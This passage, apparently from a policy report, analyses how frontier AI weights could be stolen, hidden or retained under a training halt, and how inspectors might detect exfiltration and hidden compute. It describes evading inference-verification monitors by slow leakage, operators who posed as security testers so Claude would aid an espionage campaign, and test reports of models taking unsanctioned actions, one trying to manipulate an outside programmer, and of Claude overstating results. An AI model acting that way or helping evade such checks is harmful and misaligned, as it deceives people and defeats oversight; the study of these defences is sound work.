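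Lohn thinks China's reasons for stealing weights are growing. Leading models now offer a tactical advantage in cyber operations, and China cannot test Mythos without stealing it because Anthropic does not sell access there. But he thinks China also has a reason to hold back, because Chinese developers compete mainly by offering cheap models that are good enough for most purposes, and a stolen frontier model would be of limited use for that. A shutdown could make theft more likely, because outsiders could then use the model only by stealing a copy.

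### How long a model takes to leave

If a thief has to send the weights out over a slow channel, the size of the files sets a minimum time for the theft. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers a guarded data centre whose owner is suspected of cheating. Inspectors monitor its cables and block other ways of getting data out. The researcher expects they could limit hidden leaks to a few kilobits a second, using components that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the cluster. The study took three weeks, and the researcher asks readers to look for channels it missed.

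Over a network connection limited to 5 kilobits a second, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 3.5 years to send out, and a 1-terabyte model would take about 51 years. But an insider with a portable drive could take the whole terabyte home the same evening, so a site that limits its network traffic also has to search its staff.

Compression can greatly shorten these times. Engineers usually compress a model by no more than about four times, because it still has to run efficiently. A thief can compress it further, into a file that does not run, then rebuild the model later and repair the damage with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small Chinese model. They reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, rebuilt it and trained it on a billion tokens, around 0.01 per cent of the text in its original training. Its score on MMLU,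 a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing, so nearly all the ability had survived in the compressed file.

The reported sixteenfold compression is closer to fourteenfold, because it reduces the model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. The saving is about sevenfold for a model already stored at 8 bits per weight, and smaller still for Kimi K3, which averages about 4.5 bits per weight as released.

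| Time to leave at 5 kilobits a second | As stored | At 1.15 bits per weight | At 0.1 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, one byte each | 3.5 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 51 years | 7 years | 8 months |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion weights) | 79 years | 20 years | 1.8 years |

The last column is speculative. Brown and colleagues suggest that 0.1 bits per weight may be possible because Llama-3-70B, compressed that far, still had weights numerically close to the originals. However, they lacked the resources to test fully how well it worked. Their results for Qwen2-7B, a model between these two in size, are less alarming. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its exam score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, though they had repaired it with only a twentieth as much text as they used for the smaller model.

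A public service cannot limit its output to 5 kilobits a second, because it has to send answers to its customers. Brown and colleagues therefore also modelled a thief who has already broken into such a service and hides the weights in its ordinary output. The theft takes *T* days, where *T* is the size of the compressed model divided by the amount hidden each day. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

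Under Brown and colleagues' highest assumptions for a text-only service, the hidden flow is about 56 kilobits a second. Stealing a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each would take 6,000 days, and at a daily detection risk of 0.1 per cent the thief would have a 0.25 per cent chance of finishing. Compressing the model by a factor of 32 cuts the time to about 188 days and raises that chance to 83 per cent. But that leaves only half a bit per weight, and the small Qwen model's exam score had already dropped by eight points at a slightly gentler setting. Brown and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their calculation, that it keeps the daily risk the same however fast the thief works.

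A halt on training would do little to prevent the repair. Training a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require approval only above 10²² FLOP, so a thief could restore the model with a training run too small to need approval.

Brown and colleagues found watermarking the most promising defence. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a copy's weights that records where and when the developer made it. The pattern survived further training, but they did not test it against attempts to remove it. If each customer's copy carried a different mark, inspectors could tell whether a copy had come from an armed force, a contractor or the developer, but only once they had found it.

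### Looking for weights hidden in a model's answers

A developer can also check its model's answers for hidden data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe one method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A language model picks each token partly at random. If the server records the seed, the number used to generate those random choices, a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and compare the answers. A thief who hides data in the choice of words must sometimes pick a token that the second server would not have picked.

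The two servers do not always agree even when nobody is cheating, because small rounding differences between machines can change a close choice. A thief can hide data in those differences. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity could carry hidden data, which would make a theft at least 200 times slower. If a service with a 1-terabyte model sent out 1 terabyte a day, a theft that might have taken one day would take more than 200. If the thief could also compress the model sevenfold, the theft would take about a month.

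Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a leak lasting months or years may not matter, because the model could be out of date before the thief has all of it. That is reasonable while developers keep releasing better models, but under a halt the model could still be current when a slow theft finishes.

A practical alarm has proved harder to design. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that went off at the first token the earlier method rated dangerous. It went off on nearly every harmless stream of answers and missed an attacker who did not know the seed. Their own test, which adds up weaker evidence over many answers, caught every simulated leak by that attacker, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

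An attacker who knew the seed could sometimes avoid detection by leaking more slowly. On one model, the new test missed all such leaks over 250 answers, at rates of up to 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a 70-billion-weight model compressed to 1.15 bits per weight would still take a very long time, because it would require about 2.6 trillion tokens of output. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method does not protect such small secrets.

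In October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype of such a check, which runs on its live service and confirms that answers come from a specified set of weights. As part of the work it began signing its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Because the model's owner runs these checks, they can help it catch an intruder but give a foreign government no reason to trust the owner.

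### Erasing a machine and erasing a model

Suppose a defence ministry agrees to delete a model and invites inspectors to watch. It can overwrite a server's memory in front of them, but they then have to trust the server's own report that nothing remains. A stronger cryptographic method is called a proof of secure erasure. The inspectors fill the machine's whole memory with random data, then send queries that the machine can answer only if it still holds all of that data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine with 10 terabytes of memory has no room for both 10 terabytes of random data and a model. The inspectors must also disconnect the machine so that it cannot use another machine's memory.

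The proof covers only the memory that the inspector knows about. MIRI warns that an owner could use undeclared hard drives to get round scheduled memory wipes. Small gaps also matter because models can be compressed. If the inspector left 1 per cent of those 10 terabytes unfilled, the remaining 100 gigabytes could hold nearly ten copies of a 70-billion-weight model compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. A trillion-weight model compressed to the same degree would need 144 gigabytes and would not fit.

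Even if the ministry could prove that it had erased the model from every declared machine, it might still have another copy in a safe, at a contractor's office or on an unlisted server. No test of the declared machines could reveal that copy. Proving that no copy exists would require accounting for every place the files could have gone since the developer created them.

A complete training log would list each checkpoint and transfer, and inspectors could ask the owner to account for every one, including any missing backups. But a log that starts on the day of the shutdown cannot show what happened earlier. Barnett adds that even a tamper-proof log kept throughout training could miss weights that someone extracted by reading signals from the hardware.

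Physical inspection can find things missing from the logs, but sampling works poorly against a single copy. If a share *p* of machines breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* machines perfectly, MIRI gives their chance of catching at least one as 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 50 of a site's 1,000 servers had hidden drives, checking 60 servers would find at least one of the drives about 95 per cent of the time. If only one server had a hidden drive, the same check would find it 6 per cent of the time, and inspectors would have to open 950 servers to be 95 per cent sure of finding it. Sampling is therefore better at catching a forbidden training run, which needs many machines, than a retained copy, which needs only one drive that may not even be at the site.

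Severe penalties can partly make up for imperfect inspections. A MIRI researcher assumes that an owner will cheat only when the risk of discovery is low, in which case even an imperfect inspection can deter cheating. Deterrence can make a government less likely to keep a copy, but it does not prove to a rival that the copy is gone.

### Whether verifiable deletion is possible in principle

Barnett writes that "the verifiable deletion of AI model weights is an unsolved problem." His strongest reason is that the developer itself may be trying to keep the model, and it can copy the model far more easily than an outsider can. It can openly make a copy as an ordinary backup, months before anyone orders a shutdown, and then leave it off the list of copies. An armed force with a lawfully supplied model could do the same.

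The best case against Barnett's view is a model that has been under outside control from the first day of training. Suppose inspectors had limited all outgoing data to 5 kilobits a second and searched everyone who left. At that rate, at most 20 gigabytes could have leaked in one year. A trillion-weight model takes up 144 gigabytes at 1.15 bits per weight, so no full copy could have left that way, and destroying every memory device on the site would destroy the model. This assurance would be weaker if models could be compressed to 0.1 bits per weight, because the same model would then take up only 12.5 gigabytes.

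Such a site would make deletion a matter of guarding a building, which governments know more about. The owner would have to accept foreign inspectors before anyone knew whether the model was dangerous, and could not sell the model to the public over the internet. Developers have trained and sold today's frontier models under much looser conditions, so Barnett's claim holds for those models. For future models, the claim reflects a lack of preparation as much as a limit of the technology.

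If a developer only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, it could destroy the key and make every encrypted copy useless, including any it had lost track of. This would be worthwhile against forgotten backups, which an honest developer might otherwise never find. But inspectors would need to know that nobody had copied the key, which is much harder to guard than the model because it is so small. At 5 kilobits a second, a 256-bit key could leave in about a twentieth of a second. The weights also have to be decrypted to run, and the owner could copy them at that point.

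### Joint custody and models kept on purpose

Since nobody can prove deletion, two governments might agree to lock up a model instead. They could seal an encrypted copy in a guarded vault and divide the key so that neither could open it alone. Inspectors from both sides could check the seals as often as they liked. Before sealing the copy, they could run it with recorded prompts and seeds, much as Rinberg and colleagues do, to confirm that the owner had handed over the real model.

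A defence ministry might accept this more readily than deletion because it could get the model back. If the agreement promised to return the model after a proven breach by the other side, the ministry would have less reason to hide a copy as insurance. Researchers could also study the model under supervision. But under that promise, a false alarm could put a dangerous model back into use just when both governments were most frightened.

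Joint custody would not show that the sealed copy was the only one, because a party could hand over a genuine copy and secretly keep another, as it could under an order to delete. The vault would also be an obvious target for theft, and a host government that kept a spare key could seize the model. Custody is therefore most useful for two governments that want to keep their promises but fear being left without the model if the other cheats.

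Some developers already have a policy of keeping old models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any later models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, some users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians.

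These policies mean that a retired model normally still exists, though they have nothing to do with evading a shutdown. A government that wanted such a model destroyed would have to order its deletion explicitly and override any promise to preserve it. If the developer refused to delete the model but agreed to have it sealed, the government would at least know where one copy was.

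## What a retained copy could be used for

The uses of an unsealed copy depend first on how many instances the available chips can run. A model whose weights take up 1 terabyte needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the holder allows 16 chips per instance, which leaves 280 gigabytes for the text the model is processing, 10,000 chips can run 625 instances.

The figure of 625 copies is based only on what fits in memory. Each copy can work on many requests at once, so together they could handle several thousand tasks at the same time, though each task would run more slowly. But every group of sixteen chips needs fast internal links, some chips will always be broken, and the whole stock would draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. The holder would also need people to assign the work and check the results. The illustration doesn't account for the model's abilities,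 which differ widely from one kind of weapon to another.

### Cyber operations

The evidence is best for cyber operations, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a 32-step test called The Last Ones, in which the attacker starts with a foothold in a company's network and tries to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete solution, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the test in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Kimi K3 finished it in 1 of 10 attempts.

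A month later, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, but both results suggest that the newer checkpoint is more capable. An armed force that kept the earlier files would probably have a weaker weapon than one that kept the later files, even though both copies could accurately be called "Mythos Preview".

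Neither network had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's hardest test so far, Zero Energy, more closely resembles a well-protected company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with signed or encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on its computers and no planted route in. AISI told the models only to take control of the research department's Windows machines. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run.

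If a retained copy worked at the median speed on one attack at a time, 625 copies could make about 970 attempts a day. This estimate is rough at best, because OpenAI does not publish Astra's size and real networks vary. The test was also easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and nobody was watching the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

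An operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 shows how a state might divide the work between people and an AI. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude scanned networks, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90 per cent. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about that figure, and Anthropic has some commercial interest in describing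 its model as capable.

The campaign ended because Anthropic was monitoring how Claude was used. The operators had got Claude to help by claiming to work for security firms doing defensive tests, but Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned their accounts as it found them over the next ten days. An agency running its own copy would have no supplier to notice the attack or cut off access. This may be the most valuable thing a retained copy offers a hacking unit, since the operators' other tools were mostly free.

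An open-weight model offers the same freedom, and attackers are using it. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026, lets a hacker connect any of several language models to a set of attack tools. In November the FBI warned that some intruders had gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the bureau as finding that attackers most often chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. The security company CrowdStrike says that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

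For attacks on neglected systems, a secret copy of a closed model adds fairly little to what anyone can download. It adds more when the attacker needs a new way to break in. UK AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to use one to run its own instructions on the target, whereas the most capable models did so with 20 on average. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A halt that stopped further training could keep them from catching up, which would benefit anyone who had kept a copy of Astra.

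### Biological weapons

A retained copy's usefulness for making biological weapons depends on how much its explanations help the person doing the laboratory work. Having 625 copies hardly matters, because a laboratory could consult a single one. The one large randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main sequence, against about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

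Since so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but not significantly. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, draws a more positive conclusion from AISI's own testing. It states that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Both findings could be right if the models help with separate tasks but rarely help a beginner complete all of them.

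Both also concern beginners using models from 2025 or earlier, whereas an armed force would have trained staff and, perhaps, a 2026 model. Anthropic's judgement in June 2026 is more relevant to that case. It wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A state programme is about as well resourced as a threat actor can be, so advice that saves its scientists months could be useful even if it would leave a novice stuck. But no public experiment has measured this, and Anthropic based its judgement on tests of the model, not on observing a weapons programme.

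### Targeting, planning and autonomous weapons

A military headquarters would use a general-purpose model mostly for reading and writing, such as summarising reports, comparing possible plans and drafting orders. The American military reportedly used Claude for such work during the war with Iran. The model cannot find a target that no sensor has detected. Targeting also depends on satellites and drones, software that combines their data, and current information about where friendly troops and civilians are. An armed force that already has all this would get much more from a retained copy than a militia that stole the same files.

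A large model is also poorly suited to running on board a weapon. A small drone could not carry thirteen chips and supply the roughly 9 kilowatts they draw at full load. The model could direct drones from a command post, but they would lose its help whenever an enemy jammed the radio link. On-board navigation and target recognition usually rely on much smaller models built for the purpose, which a shutdown aimed at frontier language models might not cover.

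China's plans involve both kinds of system. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the American intelligence firm Strider and SCSP, a group that promotes American competitiveness, describes Chinese developers offering AI for unmanned vehicles and command platforms. It found that at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centres had documented ties to China's armed forces, its defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. Chinese military writers hope that robots able to sense and act for themselves will let an army "trade computing power for time", but the companies making such robots for military use are at an early stage. Strider and SCSP have an interest in making the Chinese effort sound formidable, though their report also suggests that much of it has yet to happen.

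General models can help indirectly, by writing the specialised software. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the misuse Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 included attempts to use Claude for weapons software. Once such a program works, it can run without the model that helped write it, so deleting the model would not disable the program.

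### Building a successor

A copy that could do AI research would let its holder develop models more advanced than the copy itself. Barnett thinks people may be especially tempted to build models that automate AI research, because the danger is less obvious than that of a more direct threat.

Zero Energy offers some evidence that models are developing the necessary work habits. AISI found that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. But an attacker usually learns quickly whether an attack has worked, whereas someone with an idea for a better language model may have to train one to test the idea.

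That forces the holder to divide the chips. Suppose all 10,000 are H100s, with half running 312 copies as researchers and half reserved for training. At full speed, the training half would take about two weeks to match the computing that went into Kimi K2.5, and about five months to match Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Chips run well below full speed in real training, so the true times would be longer. A covert team could train a useful model on that hardware, but it would have time for few failed runs of the larger size.

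The copies would be most useful for work that needs less computing power, such as writing and checking training code, producing training examples for a specialised model, or searching for more efficient methods. Early evidence from MIRI suggests that people developed many such methods on small clusters. The holder could also get more from the original weights by letting the model work longer on each problem. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

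A retained copy would probably help a competent team build a better tool for a particular job. It is much less clear that a copy of a current model could produce a far more capable general successor without the help of top human researchers. That could change with the next model, and someone holding a copy might discover the change before any outsider.

### What armed forces have done with open models

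Public reporting on military adaptation of downloaded models goes back to 2024, when Reuters described ChatBIT. Researchers from Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT by further training an early version of Meta's Llama, with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 military dialogue records. They wanted it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not recall the files. The published work described a research project, not a system in service, and its base model is now far out of date.

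In 2025, APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, used an AI model in a real but simple operation. Its malware, LameHug, sent written instructions to an open-weight Qwen model on Hugging Face and ran the commands that came back. Because LameHug didn't carry all its commands with it, it was harder for security scanners to recognise. In Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, an engineer at the American research organisation MITRE calls the operation "fairly primitive" and thinks it was a trial. Hugging Face could have cut off LameHug's access to the model, a risk the group would have avoided by running a copy on its own server.

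By 2026 state-linked groups no longer had to do much adapting, because ARTEX could connect them to a model that someone else had trained. Microsoft attributed an October attack through the backup company ConnectWise to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. iAfrica reports that the group used ARTEX to try to reach more than 2,250 customers' systems, and that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 it had compromised. These reports concern espionage groups whose exact ties to the armed forces are often unclear. Little is known about what the Chinese or Russian military runs on its own closed networks.

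Safeguards that a developer trains into a model may not constrain someone who holds its weights. Open-weight models also appeal to an army because the supplier cannot change or withdraw them, which UK AISI lists as a benefit for ordinary users. An army would gain from secretly keeping a closed model only to the extent that it was better than the open-weight ones. In July 2026, closed models were four to seven months ahead on AISI's cyber tests.

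### How a copy loses value

If development continues elsewhere, a frozen copy will quickly fall behind newer models. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, after one year the newest models would handle tasks nearly six times as long as the copy could, and after two years about 34 times as long. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded it. There was a similar gap in Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed at a task that its successor completed every time.

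A halt would stop rivals from overtaking the copy, but its targets would still change as companies fixed flaws and replaced old systems. The copy would also lack information about software released after its training unless someone supplied it. Haigh advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours, which would shrink an attacker's stock of known weaknesses faster. An old copy could remain good at analysing intercepted documents long after it had become mediocre at hacking, because the analyst provides new reports with each request.

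The holder also needs people who can build a working system around the model. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for orchestration, the ability to organise models and tools into a sustained operation, and no longer for technical skill. A secret unit could therefore manage with fewer expert hackers, but it would still need engineers to run the copy.

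Secrecy also limits the choice of targets. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces conspicuous traffic, and the Chinese group's use of Claude in 2025 involved several operations a second, faster than any person could work. Defenders may recognise that an AI system is attacking them, but they will find it harder to tell which one. As long as thousands of people use open-weight models, an attack with a banned copy can pass for one of theirs if it does nothing those models cannot do. A string of new browser exploits would attract more attention. A cautious holder would have to use the copy mainly where an open-weight model would do nearly as well, save it for an emergency, or limit it to analysis and research that leave no trace on anyone else's network.

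Unreliable behaviour makes this worse. In the 2025 campaign, Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. More recent models have also taken unsanctioned actions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran 122 tests with seven models in July 2026 and found 19 such actions in 10 of the tests. In one case, Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a programmer who was not part of the exercise.

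Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent. If that rate held in secret operations, which it might not, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action would pass 50 per cent by the ninth operation. A company can apologise for such an incident and correct the model, but a government hiding a banned copy would have to explain where the attack came from. The government could avoid this danger by keeping the copy on an isolated network, but then it could not use it to attack anyone directly.

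## Whether hidden computing capacity can be found

A copy on an isolated network sends out nothing that an investigator could trace, so a rival who suspected it existed would have to find the machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for policing AI hardware and concluded that enforcement would break down first in the search for hidden sites. Inspectors can monitor declared chips in clusters of any size, and they can count new chips at the handful of factories that make them. But smaller hidden sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and a retained copy needs only a very small site.

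### What each method observes

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes it is the clearest sign of a data centre from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

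A data centre with the computing power of 1,000 H100 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with the power of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, of a type used in 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Infrared images record the heat directly, but a hotel can give off as much heat as a small data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for what satellites can reliably find comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence of what a determined intelligence agency could do with better images. False alarms are also a problem when searching a whole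 country. A program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings it examined.

The method is also hard for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research group Epoch AI publishes its method for cataloguing data centres, but not detailed guidance on reading the images. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from more angles, but they can photograph only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

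Electricity records can reveal a data centre because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough that inspectors could plausibly check each one. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 for those above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's help, which a cheating government could forbid.

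Intercepted communications are of limited use because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they have to be placed nearby, which makes them impractical for searching a whole country.

Inspectors can improve their chances by combining methods. If three independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 per cent. However, a government that controls the airspace, the electricity company and the press can obstruct several methods at once, so their failures may not be independent.

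### How small a site inspectors could miss

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state did try, though concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. They describe the evidence on deliberate concealment as especially uncertain.

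The consequences depend on how the hidden chips are used. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier examples: 16 chips for each instance of a 1-terabyte model, chips training at full speed, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Outward signs without concealment | Instances of a retained model | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match GPT-5's training |
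|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant | 625 | 28 hours | 11 weeks |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 62 | 12 days | 2 years |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 6 | 4 months | 20 years |
| 16 | None | 1 | 2 years | about 130 years |

A search that reliably found every site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would make it hard to train a successor on the scale of GPT-5 quickly in one place. It could still miss a site running dozens of instances of a retained model, or a breach of the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, because 1,000 chips could pass the draft's training limit in under two weeks. The limit is set low to leave a margin of safety, but satellites alone could not enforce it.

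The margin would shrink as training methods improved. At the slowest rate mentioned earlier, threefold a year, in about two years 1,000 chips could do what 10,000 do today. According to Astral Codex Ten, agreements that do not rely on trust will become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

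Investigators can use sales records to look for missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

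These "chips" are almost certainly units of computing capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's total as 20 million H100-equivalents. An inspector counting serial numbers would get a different total, because a newer chip can equal several H100s and an older one only a fraction of one.

Koopmanschap and Barten also state that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers 15 per cent of the world's chips, or about 3 million. The other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden, because the catalogue includes only sites that are big and visible enough to confirm from public sources. Epoch AI has traced about 78 per cent of the world's chips to an owner, so at least 63 per cent have a known owner but no confirmed building in the catalogue. Many of these are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has tried to match to a list of chips.

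Sales records show who bought a chip, but not where it is or what it is used for. If a government is hiding chips, the registered owner may be one of its own ministries or a company it controls. Records also miss illegal sales. Epoch AI found evidence for fewer than half of the chips it thinks smugglers took to China.

The uncertainty about how many chips one country has can exceed the total number that inspectors hope to find. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including those it reaches through cloud services, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, six times the upper end of MIRI's guess at how many chips would escape a worldwide search.

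Better records would narrow such ranges before any agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing without another country's consent.

### Why estimates of the hidden stock differ

MIRI guesses that chips equivalent to 10,000 to 500,000 H100s would go undetected after a thorough search. It suggests that owners might hide some chips before the agreement starts. They might also adapt large numbers of gaming chips for AI work, but MIRI thinks inspectors would very likely notice that.

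The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret Chinese programme is higher, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to a reader's comment on the project's *Plan A* post about further research. The post does not contain the number. A reply, apparently from the project's team, did not dispute it but added that it was "before accounting for detection". The reader also quotes the project's analysis that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project gives an 80 per cent chance that the true share lies in this range.

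Most of the difference comes from the size of the world's stock. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times Epoch AI's total of 20 million for today. The median of 1.5 million is about 0.75 per cent of that larger stock. MIRI's guess is between 0.05 and 2.5 per cent of today's stock, so as shares the two estimates overlap completely. Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A gives 1.5 per cent, just above the top of the project's own range, which suggests that this figure is close to a worst case.

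The two estimates also differ in timing, since MIRI's guess is for what remains after the search and the AI Futures Project's is for what a state could divert before one. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw about 1,500 megawatts. They would fill 15 sites of 100,000 or 150 sites of 10,000, and it would be hard to keep all of those sites secret for years. The scenario gives its secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, the top of MIRI's range.

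Both figures are estimates, which both groups say are very uncertain. Their disagreement matters a great deal for judging whether a state could secretly train a successor, but hardly at all for judging whether it could keep a copy running.

### Training spread over many small sites

A state might try linking many small sites over the internet instead of using a large one. The draft by Scher and colleagues already forbids this, because it treats chips working together on one job as a single cluster. However, inspectors who found one small group of chips might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network.

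In ordinary training, thousands of chips compare results after every step, over connections thousands of times faster than home internet. A model with 405 billion weights fills 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and sending one copy over a line carrying 100 megabits a second would take 18 hours. Newer methods let each site train for longer between exchanges. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents. The largest successful run of this kind reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

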